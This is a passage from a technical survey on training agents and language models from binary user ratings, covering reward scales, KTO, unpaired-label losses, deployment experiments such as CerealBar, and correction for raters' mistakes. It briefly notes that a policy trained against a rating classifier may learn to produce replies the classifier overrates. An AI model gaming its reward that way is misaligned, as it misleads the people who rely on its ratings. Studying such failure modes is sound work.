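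Their scale is based on the assumption that praise carries much more information than blame, which is reasonable when there are many possible actions. In their game, the three to five targets among ten pictures could form 582 sets, so learning that one set is wrong still leaves 581. A CerealBar follower has only five actions, so learning that one is bad leaves four. Their decoder also produced many false disapprovals, and a small penalty reduces the harm from these errors.

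The following table shows the results of training to the end with several of these rules on one log from the help page. In this example, the old assistant gave the replies 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, every customer rated honestly, and there are enough ratings that chance doesn't matter.

| Rewards and weights | A | B | C | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old assistant | 50% | 30% | 20% | 51.5% |
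| 1/0, no weights (fine-tuning on approved examples) | 49% | 44% | 8% | 58.6% |
| 1/−0.1, weights on negatives (Chen and colleagues) | 48% | 45% | 7% | 59.1% |
| 1/0, clipped weights | 53% | 47% | 0% | 61.8% |
| +1/−1, weights on negatives (Kojima and colleagues) | 39% | 57% | 4% | 63.0% |
| +1/−1, clipped weights on negatives (Le Roux and colleagues) | 34% | 62% | 4% | 64.4% |
| +1/−1, clipped weights on everything (Suhr and Artzi) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |
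| Either scale, exact weights | 0% | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |

The clipped weight gives very different results with 1/0 and +1/−1 rewards, so a designer who clips needs to choose the scale carefully. Suhr and Artzi's rule finds the best reply here because A's approval rate is exactly 50%, which gives A an average reward of zero. If 60% of customers approved of A, the same rule would lead to a mix of 25% A and 75% B.

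The table is not a ranking for real projects. A rule that puts all its probability on one reply is best with unlimited ratings, but with thirty ratings it may pick the wrong reply. The slower rules also keep trying the alternatives, which is necessary for the next round of learning.

Le Roux and colleagues' experiments support giving negative examples more weight. Changing the baseline changes how much positive and negative examples count, and accuracy was highest when positive examples supplied only 10–20% of the total weight. Their labels came from checking final answers against known solutions, so answers marked wrong were nearly always wrong. In CerealBar's last round, praise was about 13 times as common as criticism. To bring praise down to 20% of the weight, each criticism, including any given by mistake, would have to count about fifty times as much as each piece of praise.

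Other work adjusts the reward scale directly. The Weighted-REINFORCE rule described in *AGPO* (2026) gives +λ for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so λ = 10 would match Chen and colleagues' ratio. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyzes systems that sample several answers to the same question and subtract the average reward from each answer's reward. If a share p of the answers are right, each right one gets 1 − p and each wrong one gets −p, so the rarer result has the larger effect. At p = 0.8, a right answer gets 0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. Subtracting the average suits automatically checked mathematics, but a customer on a help page sees and rates only one reply.

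### Predicting the rating

A designer can also use the ratings to train a separate classifier, p̂(x, a), that predicts whether a person would approve. The usual loss for a rating y, equal to 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, is the *cross-entropy*:

$$-\,y \log \hat{p}(x,a) - (1-y) \log\big(1 - \hat{p}(x,a)\big)$$

The policy then generates new actions, the classifier scores them, and training maximises

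$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat{p}(x,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a *reference policy*, π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The coefficient β scales the penalty for moving away.

The current policy produces every action and the classifier scores all of them, so adding a constant to the rewards again makes no difference, and the gradient needs no correction for an old policy's choices. Errors come from the classifier instead, and the policy may learn to produce replies that the classifier overrates. The approach also needs enough ratings to train a good classifier. Chen and colleagues rejected it because they had too few, but a large service has more. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual rates of heart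 reactions over ten policy updates.

If people only press "like", the classifier has no definite negative examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train two models together, one for whether the person was satisfied and one for whether such a reply tends to get a press at all. Suppose the models estimate that a reply satisfies 60% of people and that 20% of satisfied people press the button. The chance of no press is then 0.88, and the chance that a person is satisfied but doesn't press is 0.48. A reply with no press therefore enters training as 55% approval (0.48/0.88) instead of as a disapproval.

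Wang and colleagues proved that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet, because the estimates come from the two models still being trained. Their experiments also simulated the presses, using datasets with known labels.

### KTO: good and bad without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, skips the separate classifier and trains a language model directly on replies labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on a theory of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method defines a reply's implied reward as the amount by which training has raised its log-probability:

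$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The value of a reply y is then

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of λ_D − v over good replies and λ_U − v over bad ones. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. It stops the model from making progress by raising the probability of replies indiscriminately, because z₀ then rises too. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it from mismatched pairs, each with one user's message and the reply to another.

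The curve flattens at both ends, so a bad reply counts for less and less in KTO's updates as it becomes very unlikely. This limits the damage from negative examples, but only after the reply's probability has fallen much further than it must under propensity weighting. At the common setting β = 0.1 and with z₀ at zero, a tenfold drop in a reply's probability reduces its weight in the update by only about 1%, whereas propensity weighting reduces it by 90%. The probability of a long reply can change by many orders of magnitude, so this may be acceptable for a chatbot, but a follower with five actions would need a much larger β.

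KTO also ignores replies that are labelled good but to which the model assigns an extremely low probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because such a label may be wrong, but they acknowledge that the model may also fail to learn rare replies that really are good.

The weights λ_D and λ_U make up for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the good examples' total weight be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones, and they suggest giving bad examples even more weight when avoiding harm matters most. With the ratio of praise to criticism in CerealBar's last round, the 1 to 1.5 range would require giving each bad example about 9 to 13 times the weight of a good one.

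KTO matched or outperformed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one set of mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO scored 40.0%. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one reply from each pair. An even simpler method with rewards of +1 and −1 matched DPO on every model except the largest, but it was sensitive to its settings.

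The labels in these tests came from comparisons, with the preferred reply marked good and the other bad. Real thumbs-down ratings don't come with a matching thumbs-up for the same message. KTO still beat DPO on one model after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples, which shows that it can work with imbalanced data, but not how well it works when users rate only some kinds of reply.

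### The policy as its own classifier

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the same implied reward (multiplied by β) in an ordinary classification loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log \sigma(r_\theta - \delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[w(x)\, \log \sigma(\delta - r_\theta)\big]$$

For matched pairs of replies, the basic version of this loss is provably always higher than DPO's, so making it small makes DPO's small too. The shift δ, set halfway between the average implied rewards of good and bad replies, narrows the gap between the two losses.

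The weight w(x) corrects for an imbalance in real ratings. If an assistant writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up ratings concern writing and most thumbs-down ratings concern code. A model trained on them could learn to avoid code altogether. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate the probability that a message comes from the thumbs-up set, then divide it by the probability that the message comes from the thumbs-down set. A coding request with a 20% chance of being in the thumbs-up set gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. This weight corrects for which messages drew each kind of rating, unlike propensity weighting, which corrects for which reply the old policy chose.

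The two papers report conflicting results with log σ. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's σ with log σ for both good and bad replies, the score on the mathematics test fell by 11 points. Jung and colleagues used log σ with their shift and did about as well as DPO, while KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on one of their datasets. With log σ, training still strongly raises the probability of good replies that the model rates as unlikely, so it should help when labels are reliable and hurt when they aren't. Neither group tested that explanation against real users' mistakes.

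### Recent work with unpaired labels

Newer methods extend these losses to other models and other sources of labels. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it over several steps. A reply's exact probability is hard to calculate for these models, so the method uses an estimated lower bound. An automatic judge gave the trained model win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% on two test sets.

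Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapt a model to one person's writing. They treat that person's texts as good examples and other people's as bad ones. This unfairly penalises whatever good writers have in common, such as a clear headline. Their correction estimates the overlap, α, and subtracts it from the negative part of the loss:

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\big\{0,\; L^{-}_{\text{others}} - \alpha\, L^{-}_{\text{own}}\big\}$$

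L⁻ is the average loss from treating a set of texts as bad. With α = 0.3, for example, the method treats 30% of the negative set as texts the person might have written and removes their share of the penalty. The corrected loss beat both KTO and Jung and colleagues' method on five writing tasks. The same correction could help a service whose thumbs-down replies include many good ones, but the service would have to estimate α from a checked sample of its own ratings.

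## Which design choices matter when real people give the ratings

Researchers tested most of the training rules above on fixed datasets, with labels from an answer key or from earlier comparisons, but Suhr and Artzi tested theirs on people. Over 11 rounds of CerealBar, they collected 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions for $15,944, or about 34 cents per instruction. The follower carried out 66.7% of instructions correctly in the first round and 82.1% in the last, and the average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points per game. Most of the improvement came in the first six rounds. Suhr and Artzi suspect that the network had reached its limit by then. If so, a larger one could have learned more from the same ratings.

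### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

The game log doesn't contain a correct path for each instruction, so a program can't score the follower. Suhr and Artzi instead drew 800 instructions at random from each round and paid workers to watch an animation of the follower and say whether it had done what the leader asked. They drew only from instructions that the follower had finished, and counted every rebooted instruction as a failure:

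$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{judged correct}}{\text{judged}} \times \frac{\text{finished}}{\text{finished} + \text{rebooted}}$$

In the first round, leaders rebooted 15.2% of instructions, so an accuracy of 66.7% means that the judges approved of about 79% of the finished ones. By the last round, leaders rebooted 8.7% and the judges approved of about 90% of the finished ones. Roughly a third of the gain therefore came from fewer reboots, and the rest came from better work on finished instructions.

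About a fifth of the judged instructions had three judges each, who failed to agree on only 3.6% of these. The judges came from the expert group of players. They knew the game well, but they probably also shared the leaders' idea of a good execution.

The judges also marked specific mistakes. Missed cards fell from 11.1% of instructions to 6.1%, and unwanted cards from 11.4% to 4.6%. Unnecessary steps were the only common mistake that did not become rarer, at 5.8% in the first round and 6.3% in the last. This may be because a leader who is happy with the follower's progress keeps pressing "good", even during a detour. The extra steps then earn +1 like any others, and a learner with a discount factor of zero loses nothing by taking longer.

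### How much of the gain came from the users

Leaders' instructions also changed. The share that named exactly one card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, and the share that named several fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Instructions that name several cards are harder to follow because one wrong card can lead to further mistakes. Leaders also mentioned landmarks such as trees and ponds less often.

After the last round, Suhr and Artzi redeployed the first policy alongside the final one to separate the effect of easier instructions from that of a better policy. Leaders were randomly assigned to one of the two and weren't told which. Over 571 games, the unchanged first policy scored 70.4%, up from 66.7% when it was new, and the final policy scored 83.6%. The leaders' adaptation therefore accounts for 3.7 points, or roughly a fifth, of the 16.9-point rise from the first policy's original score to the final policy's.

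That fifth is a rough estimate. With 400 judged instructions per policy, each figure could be off by about three points, so adaptation may account for anywhere from almost none to nearly half of the gain. The 13-point gap between the two policies is much too large to be due to chance.

The comparison could still favour the final policy, because leaders had formed their habits while playing with its recent predecessors. A test on old games between two humans avoids this, since nobody in those games had adapted to any agent. The follower got full credit only if it picked up the right cards and stopped exactly where the human had. Its score rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4, so some of what it had learned didn't depend on its current leaders.

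Two other projects used the same control. In one, Chen and colleagues inferred ratings from people's next messages in the picture-selection game. In the other, *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a system to answer questions from a single Wikipedia paragraph.

| Deployment | Measure | First policy, when new | First policy, brought back at the end | Final policy |
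| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CerealBar | Instructions carried out correctly | 66.7% | 70.4% | 83.6% |
| Picture selection | Games won | 31.4% | 33.0% | 81.9% |
| Question answering | Answers rated "correct" | 47.7% | 47.9% | 69.4% |

In the last two, adaptation made almost no difference. Players of the picture game did change their language, using about a fifth fewer different words by the third round of the longest-running version, but this did little to help the first policy. In the question-answering task, people had little reason to adapt, since they earned a flat $0.65 for each question and rating, and the instructions told them to ask things they didn't already know. By contrast, a CerealBar leader chooses what to delegate, plays many turns with the same follower and earns more when it succeeds. Customers on a help page are probably somewhere in between, since they can't choose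 their problem but can learn how to phrase it.

To run this control, a service only has to save a copy of the first policy and assign it to a random share of users at the end, although it may not want to give many customers a policy it knows is worse.

### Five designs side by side

In a second experiment, which cost $16,769, Suhr and Artzi ran five designs at once for up to five rounds, with 200 games per design in each round. Each human leader cycled through the agents in their own random order, so no design got easier leaders than the others. Four of the designs began from the same policy.

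| Design | What differed | Round 1 | Later rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With propagation | Nothing (same as the main experiment) | 70.6% | 80.3% in round 3, 81.0% in round 4 |
| Simple reward | Only the timing rule, with no propagation or exceptions | 70.6% | 78.1% in round 3, then caught up |
| No negative ratings | Deleted all criticism and reboots before propagation | 70.6% | 76.8% in round 4 |
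| Fewer demonstrations | Began from 2,114 human instructions instead of 8,790 | 34.8% | 64.2% in round 5 |
| Demonstrations only | Added games between two humans instead of rated games | 70.6% | Similar to propagation, but ran for only three rounds |

Propagation led only briefly, although early trials had looked much more promising. This is good news for designers, since the simple rule needs no knowledge of the game.

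Deleting the negative ratings made no visible difference in the first two rounds. By round 4 it had lowered performance by 4.2 points, and leaders were also rebooting more often.

Given the same number of games, training on ratings worked about as well as training on demonstrations. This is probably the most useful result for anyone with a limited budget, because a demonstration game takes two people, while a rated game takes one person and the agent, which learns as they play.

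However, this equivalence was measured with an agent that already got 70% of instructions right. The agent with fewer demonstrations began with 312 fewer human games, and by round 5, after learning from about 800 rated games of its own, it was still below the point where the others started. In round 1, only 2% of its games got a positive review. Kojima and colleagues had seen in pilot studies that a poor first system frustrates people, who then provide little for it to learn from. Ratings can improve a weak agent, but collecting a few hundred more demonstrations at the start would have been cheaper.

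Each design ran only once. The margins of error that Suhr and Artzi report, about one point either way, account for which instructions were chosen for judging but not for which games a design learned from. In their own system, Gao and colleagues trained the same starting model on ten different sets of 200 rated answers, and its F1 scores on a common test had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. CerealBar's rounds were larger, and its agent combined ten separately trained networks, so its results should vary less. But a two-point lead in a single round is still weak evidence that propagation helps at all, and the four-point drop from deleting negative ratings would be more convincing after a second run.

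### Six ways to learn from people's replies

Chen and colleagues compared three training methods, each with the binary decoder and with the three-way one. The methods were fine-tuning on approved examples, a policy gradient with a reward of −0.1 for disapproval, and KTO. The comparison and its follow-up took four weeks, 7,230 games and $11,180. All six versions began with the same policy, which won 31.4% of its games:

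| Training method | Decoder | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved examples only | Binary | 55.1% | 66.9% | 78.7% |
| Approved examples only | Three-way | 55.8% | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Policy gradient | Binary | 50.0% | 64.4% | 70.7% |
| Policy gradient | Three-way | 56.8% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| KTO | Binary | 45.1% | 52.0% | 46.9% |
| KTO | Three-way | 50.0% | 61.7% | 66.1% |

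The leading version ran for three more rounds. It stayed at about 77% for the first two and reached 81.9% in the third. Two humans playing together won all 50 of their games, so there was still room to improve.

In the last round, the model won 82% of games, although its selections matched what a human annotator would have chosen on only 52% of turns, up from 31%. It could win despite often misunderstanding because the person had several turns in which to correct it. On a help page, a customer might similarly get the right answer only on the third attempt, and many customers would have left by then.

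Training only on approved examples came out ahead in round 3, but the lead is uncertain. Each figure comes from about 330 games, so the eight-point gap for the binary decoder is probably real, while the gap of less than four points for the three-way decoder could easily be chance. In round 1, the best version of all used negative examples. The methods also differed in that only fine-tuning on approved examples used *label smoothing*, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain of each answer and may have contributed to the lead.

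KTO's failure is harder to dismiss. By round 2, the version with the binary decoder was producing meaningless commands, such as an instruction to deselect the word "select". For round 3, Chen and colleagues blocked malformed commands and changed KTO's weights, but its choices remained poor. They suspect the cause was how they ran KTO, which continued from its previous parameters in every round because that had worked better in pilot studies, while the other methods retrained from an early starting point. The failure is therefore evidence against repeated fine-tuning with KTO, but weaker evidence about a single round of it.

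### Ratings for answers to questions

Gao and colleagues trained a system that first predicts whether the paragraph contains an answer. If so, it highlights the words it predicts are the answer. The person reads the result in context and picks "correct", "partially correct" or "wrong".

One rating therefore has to serve for two actions, and each gets its own reward:

| Action | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
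| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding that there is no answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Deciding that there is an answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choosing the words | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The zero in the last column avoids wrongly penalizing the first decision. Even if the highlighted words are wrong, the paragraph may contain an answer elsewhere, so you can't tell from the rating whether that decision was right.

The starting model had learned from only 512 labelled questions. Its F1 score, which measures how well the words in its answers overlap with those in a human's, rose from 39.2 to 66.6 over nine rounds and 1,831 rated answers, at a cost of $3,330. To provide reliable test questions, people were sometimes asked to answer their own question instead of rating the system's answer. They found out which task they would do only after asking the question, so the test questions were like the ordinary ones.

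Most of this gain came from learning when to say that there was no answer. More than a third of the test questions had no answer in the paragraph, and the score on these rose from 12.5 to 64 after the first round and to 74.1 by the end. On questions that did have an answer, it rose only from 55.4 to 62. By a quick calculation, the unanswerable questions account for about 85% of the total improvement. The system learned from ratings whether to answer much faster than it learned to find the right words.

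Gao and colleagues also compared variants, in a further 5,079 interactions:

- **More frequent updates.** Training after every 100 ratings instead of every 200 worked about equally well.
- **A weaker start.** With 128 labelled questions instead of 512, the share of answers rated "correct" rose from 27% to 56% over five rounds but stayed well behind.
- **A single decision.** A version that treated "no answer" as one more choice of words was clearly worse at recognising unanswerable questions.
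- **A start from another field.** A model trained on a large set of questions about news articles did best of all, even though every question in that set had an answer. In its first round, the system said "no answer" at random to 10% of questions, so that people could rate an option it would otherwise never have tried.

In these experiments, having several rounds of learning mattered more than how often they came. A model that learned from about 800 ratings of the starting model's answers in one round reached an F1 of 56.6, while a model that learned from the same number of ratings over four rounds reached 64.3. The starting model rarely gave "no answer" as its output, so even a long log of its behaviour would have few ratings of that option. After one update the system gave it often, and people could then correct it.

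### Are negative ratings worth using?

Removing negative ratings did harm in CerealBar but seemed to help in the picture game. There are several possible reasons for the difference, some better supported than others.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible actions matters, because lowering the probability of one bad choice among hundreds mostly spreads that probability over other bad choices. The rewards in the question-answering system fit this explanation. In pilot studies, Gao and colleagues settled on a penalty of −1 for a wrong choice between two options but only −0.1 for a wrong choice of words, where a long paragraph offers more than 100,000 possible selections. However, their more specific reason for the large penalty was that their models output "no answer" too often.

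Negative feedback is less informative when a system has many possible actions, but evidently it can still be useful. The best example is the earlier CerealBar system that wrote instructions. Its actions were whole sentences, so it had far more of them than the picture game, yet Kojima and colleagues trained it on negative examples with great success. Chen and colleagues cite that work for the finding that negative examples can have a helpful regularising effect.

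A criticism counted as −1 in CerealBar and −0.1 in the picture game, but this tenfold difference explains less than one might expect. Criticism was much rarer in CerealBar, so its total weight relative to praise was not very different in the two studies. In CerealBar's main experiment, that weight was about 22% of the weight of praise in the first round and 8% in the last. For the picture game, Chen and colleagues discarded some negative examples to keep about four for every five positive ones, which at −0.1 each gives them 8% of the weight of praise, before propensity weighting. A small penalty could also explain why criticism failed to help in the picture game, but not why it would hurt.

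Errors in the ratings could explain the harm. About one in five of the binary decoder's negative labels was probably wrong. If those errors caused the harm, a more accurate decoder should reduce it. With the three-way decoder, the gap between the policy gradient and approved-only training shrank from 8.0 points to 3.7, although chance could account for that. KTO, which gave criticism much more weight, won 66.1% of games with the three-way decoder and 46.9% with the binary one, a difference far too large to be chance. The malformed commands make it hard to know how much of that difference came from the labels, but this is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations so far.

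The most important difference may be how each study handled the criticised actions. Chen and colleagues dropped them from training, whereas Suhr and Artzi deleted the negative presses before propagating rewards. Suppose the follower turns the wrong way and the leader presses "bad", then the follower turns back and the leader presses "good". With the first press deleted, the wrong turn looks unrated, so it receives the +1 from the correction. The design also loses a safeguard, because the rule that discards actions after a criticised card selection can't apply once the criticism is deleted.

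So the CerealBar result compares using negative feedback with treating much of it as positive. That is a harsher test than leaving the negative feedback out, and a four-point drop is modest for such a test. The two studies may not conflict. A fair comparison would remove negative ratings from the simple-reward design, which has no propagation, but Suhr and Artzi didn't run that version.

Neither study supports removing the thumbs-down button. The CerealBar leaders still had one and didn't know that training ignored it. With only a positive button, people might rate differently, and a missing rating would be harder to interpret.

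A sensible default is to collect negative ratings and never let propagation overwrite them. How much they should count depends on the task. When there are few actions and people give ratings deliberately, counting each negative rating as a full −1, with propensity weighting, has worked. If there are many actions, or a program infers the ratings from text, a designer can start with only approved examples and add a small penalty for negative ratings if a side-by-side test supports it.

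### What "robust" covers

Suhr and Artzi call their approach robust to several design variations. The claim holds up fairly well for the designer's choices, since no change to the rewards lowered performance by more than about four points in the rounds they single out. It doesn't extend to other kinds of raters, because the raters were the same in every design.

Of the 108 leaders, 65 became experts, who earned a 50% higher bonus and lost it if they rated too seldom for two rounds. The experiment thus paid people both to keep rating and for the agent's success. Pay averaged $21.85 an hour. Each worker could play only about eight games with each agent per round, which kept any one person's habits from dominating. An open service has none of these protections by default, and a few heavy users may supply most of its ratings.

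Gao and colleagues also removed workers who behaved adversarially, for example by asking the same question every time, and state that their method assumes cooperative users. Ordinary mistakes remained. In a sample of 100 ratings from the first round, 18% were wrong, but the system still improved.

The designers also adjusted their methods after seeing the data, an advantage that a first attempt at a new task won't have. Suhr and Artzi wrote their exceptions to propagation after looking for common errors, and Gao and colleagues tuned their rewards in pilots. This matters less for CerealBar, because in the five-way comparison the simple reward did almost as well without any of the special rules.

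All five designs used a discount factor of zero, the same ceiling on the propensity weight and the same exploration rule. The follower's ten networks each vote for an action, and the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its number of votes. If all ten agree, the follower takes that action more than 99.9% of the time. If they split six to four, it takes the more popular action about 87% of the time. It therefore explores almost only where its networks disagree. That seems sensible for a game in which one bad step can ruin an instruction, but Suhr and Artzi didn't compare this rule with any other.

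These four deployment studies are also closely related. Yoav Artzi is an author of all four, they share much of their method, and they recruited their raters on Mechanical Turk. Results from ordinary users are less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) extracted feedback from conversations between people and chatbots. Training on that feedback improved scores on MTBench, a common test of chat ability, but not on a harder benchmark.

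Nine or eleven rounds may also be too few to reveal a slow decline. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 runs of up to a year, with simulated users and a small language model that trained every night on the day's apparent successes. Learning held up only where failed attempts stayed out of the training data and the user could see the outcome. In one design that met both conditions, though, most runs stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks and then declined, and by day 60 the model did no better than one that judged its own work.

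That model kept its parameters from one night to the next and trained only on its most recent data, while CerealBar's agent was retrained from scratch each round on all the data collected so far. The KTO versions of the picture game also carried their parameters over. The question-answering system did too, and it didn't collapse, but half of every training batch came from earlier rounds. None of these studies compared the two ways of retraining over a long deployment. Until a study does, keeping all the old ratings and retraining from scratch is the safer choice wherever the designer has enough computing power.

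## Raters who make random mistakes

If a designer keeps every old rating, the mistaken ones stay in the data too. About 7% of the rewards in CerealBar were wrong, as were 18% of the ratings that Gao and colleagues sampled from real users, yet both systems improved. A simple model explains how they could improve despite these mistakes, and what kind of mistakes would have prevented it.

### Mistakes as flips

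Let r be the true reward of an action, +1 if it was good and −1 if it was bad. The rater sometimes presses the wrong button. Call the probability of a false approval e₀ (the action was bad, the rating is positive) and the probability of a false disapproval e₁ (the action was good, the rating is negative). The observed reward, r̃, then has these averages:

- After a good action: (1 − e₁) − e₁ = 1 − 2e₁
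- After a bad action: e₀ − (1 − e₀) = 2e₀ − 1

A single straight line passes through both values:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = (1 - e_0 - e_1)\, r + (e_0 - e_1)$$

Mistakes therefore multiply each reward by 1 − e₀ − e₁, which shrinks the differences between rewards, and then add e₀ − e₁. Because this relation is linear, it also holds for an action's average reward.

Suppose that on the help page, reply A solves the problem for 50% of customers, B for 75% and C for 20%. Their average true rewards are 0, +0.5 and −0.6. If e₀ is 0.1 and e₁ is 0.2, the observed averages are −0.1, +0.25 and −0.52. The errors shrink B's lead over A from 0.5 to 0.35 but don't change the order of the three replies.

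If the two error rates are the same for every action in every context and add up to less than 1, the best action stays best and mistakes only slow learning down. If they add up to exactly 1, the ratings carry no information, as with a rater who presses "good" 60% of the time whatever happens (e₀ = 0.6, e₁ = 0.4). If they add up to more than 1, the worst action looks best. These results depend mainly on the rates being the same everywhere, which isn't the case if raters misjudge one kind of action more than another or flip their ratings on purpose.

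The result also depends on having only two levels of reward. Suppose raters can also answer "neutral", worth 0, but they mistakenly give −1 in half of the neutral cases. An action that is always neutral averages −0.5. An action that is good 45% of the time and bad 55% of the time still averages −0.1, so it looks better even though it is slightly worse. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) models errors in continuous rewards and notes that they can change which policy is best in this way.

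### The price in ratings

To tell two actions apart, a learner needs a number of ratings proportional to the variance of the ratings divided by the square of the gap between the averages. With equal error rates e, the gap shrinks by 1 − 2e. If both actions are good about half the time, the variance hardly changes, so the number of ratings grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

This is 1.35 at CerealBar's 7% and 6.25 at 30%. The factor is larger if both actions are nearly always good. Without mistakes, such actions get almost the same rating every time, so even a small difference shows up quickly. Mistakes hide it. The table gives the number of ratings needed, as a multiple of the number needed without mistakes:

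| Error rate e | Both actions good about half the time | One action good 95% of the time, the other 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 1.35 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 16 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 47 |
| 40% | 25 | 210 |

The same error rate therefore does more harm as a system improves. A designer who measures that harm during the first round, when the system is weak, will underestimate how many ratings the last improvements need.

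### Correcting the rewards

If the designer knows both rates, undoing the damage on average takes one line. Subtract the shift and divide by the shrinkage:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - (e_0 - e_1)}{1 - e_0 - e_1}$$

With e₀ = 0.3 and e₁ = 0.1, an approval becomes +1.33 and a disapproval −2, because this rater's disapprovals are more trustworthy. A good action then averages 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.3 × 1.33 − 0.7 × 2 = −1, as they should. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) introduced this correction for a classifier's loss function, and *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) applied it to rewards.

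The learner can't determine the rater's error rates from the ratings alone. A log with 60% approvals could come from a perfect rater judging a system that is right 60% of the time, or from the rater above judging one that is right half the time.

The correction removes the bias but makes the rewards noisier. With 30% errors of both kinds, every reward becomes +2.5 or −2.5, which has 6.25 times the variance of +1 and −1. Wang and colleagues proved that the variance of the corrected reward is never lower than that of the true reward, and that it can grow without limit as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1. For Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, their bound on the data needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)².

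In a bandit problem, correcting for raters' random mistakes is often unnecessary. With equal error rates, the correction multiplies every reward by the same number, which has the same effect as a larger step size. With unequal error rates, it also removes a constant that the mistakes add to every reward, but this makes no difference on average if the ratings are fresh and none are missing.

The shift does matter on an old log. In the help-page example, Suhr and Artzi's clipped rule ended at 100% B. If 20% of bad replies got a false approval and no good reply got a false disapproval, the same rule would end at 90% B and 10% A, however many ratings it had. Corrected rewards would bring it back to 100% B.

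A KL penalty is another exception, because mistakes shrink the rewards but not the penalty. When 30% of ratings are wrong, the penalty counts 2.5 times as much relative to the rewards, so the policy stays closer to where it began unless the designer lowers the penalty's coefficient.

Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler remedy for a classifier that predicts ratings. They weight the loss on positive examples by (1 + e₁ − e₀)/2 and the loss on negative ones by (1 + e₀ − e₁)/2, which gives 0.4 and 0.6 for the rater above. This leaves one number to choose, which they tune by cross-validation. On a synthetic dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted. The weights matter if the classifier must answer yes or no. With this rater, an action that is good only a third of the time gets approval half the time, so an uncorrected classifier would approve it.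 If the classifier's output is used only to rank replies, their order is right without the weights.

Wang and colleagues found much larger benefits from correction, but in video games rather than bandits. Across five Atari games with a noise level of 0.3, correction with known rates raised average scores by 119.8%. In CartPole, where the player earns +1 for each step that a pole stays upright, a deep Q-learning agent at a noise level of 0.7 scored 17.2 out of 200 without correction and 185.8 with it.

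Part of that benefit comes from avoiding a problem that bandits don't have. The noise in CartPole only turns +1 into −1. If it flips 70% of the rewards, each step is worth −0.4 on average, so the agent gets the highest total reward by dropping the pole at once. A bandit learner can't end the game early, so the same shift would not mislead it.

### Simulated ratings for translations

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, tested several kinds of imperfect rating on systems that translated German and Chinese into English. They first trained each system on about 190,000 translated sentences from TED talks. Each system then translated about 165,000 sentences once each, and they scored each translation with sentence-level BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, used in place of an expert's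 judgement. With exact scores, the German system gained 2.82 points and the Chinese system 1.08.

They then distorted the scores in three ways:

- **Coarse ratings.** They rounded the scores to a fixed number of levels. Six or more levels cost nothing, and with only 0 and 1 the systems still gained at least a point.
- **Variable ratings.** They added random noise that matched the spread of ratings from Mechanical Turk workers, who had judged 7,200 translations. A translation that averaged 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80 from one worker. With this much noise, the gains fell by about 30%. A fifth as much did no harm.
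- **Skewed ratings.** They raised each score to a power, to imitate raters who are harsh or generous. Most settings kept at least 90% of the gain. The harshest, which turned a score of 0.3 into 0.008, cut the Chinese system's gain by 35%.

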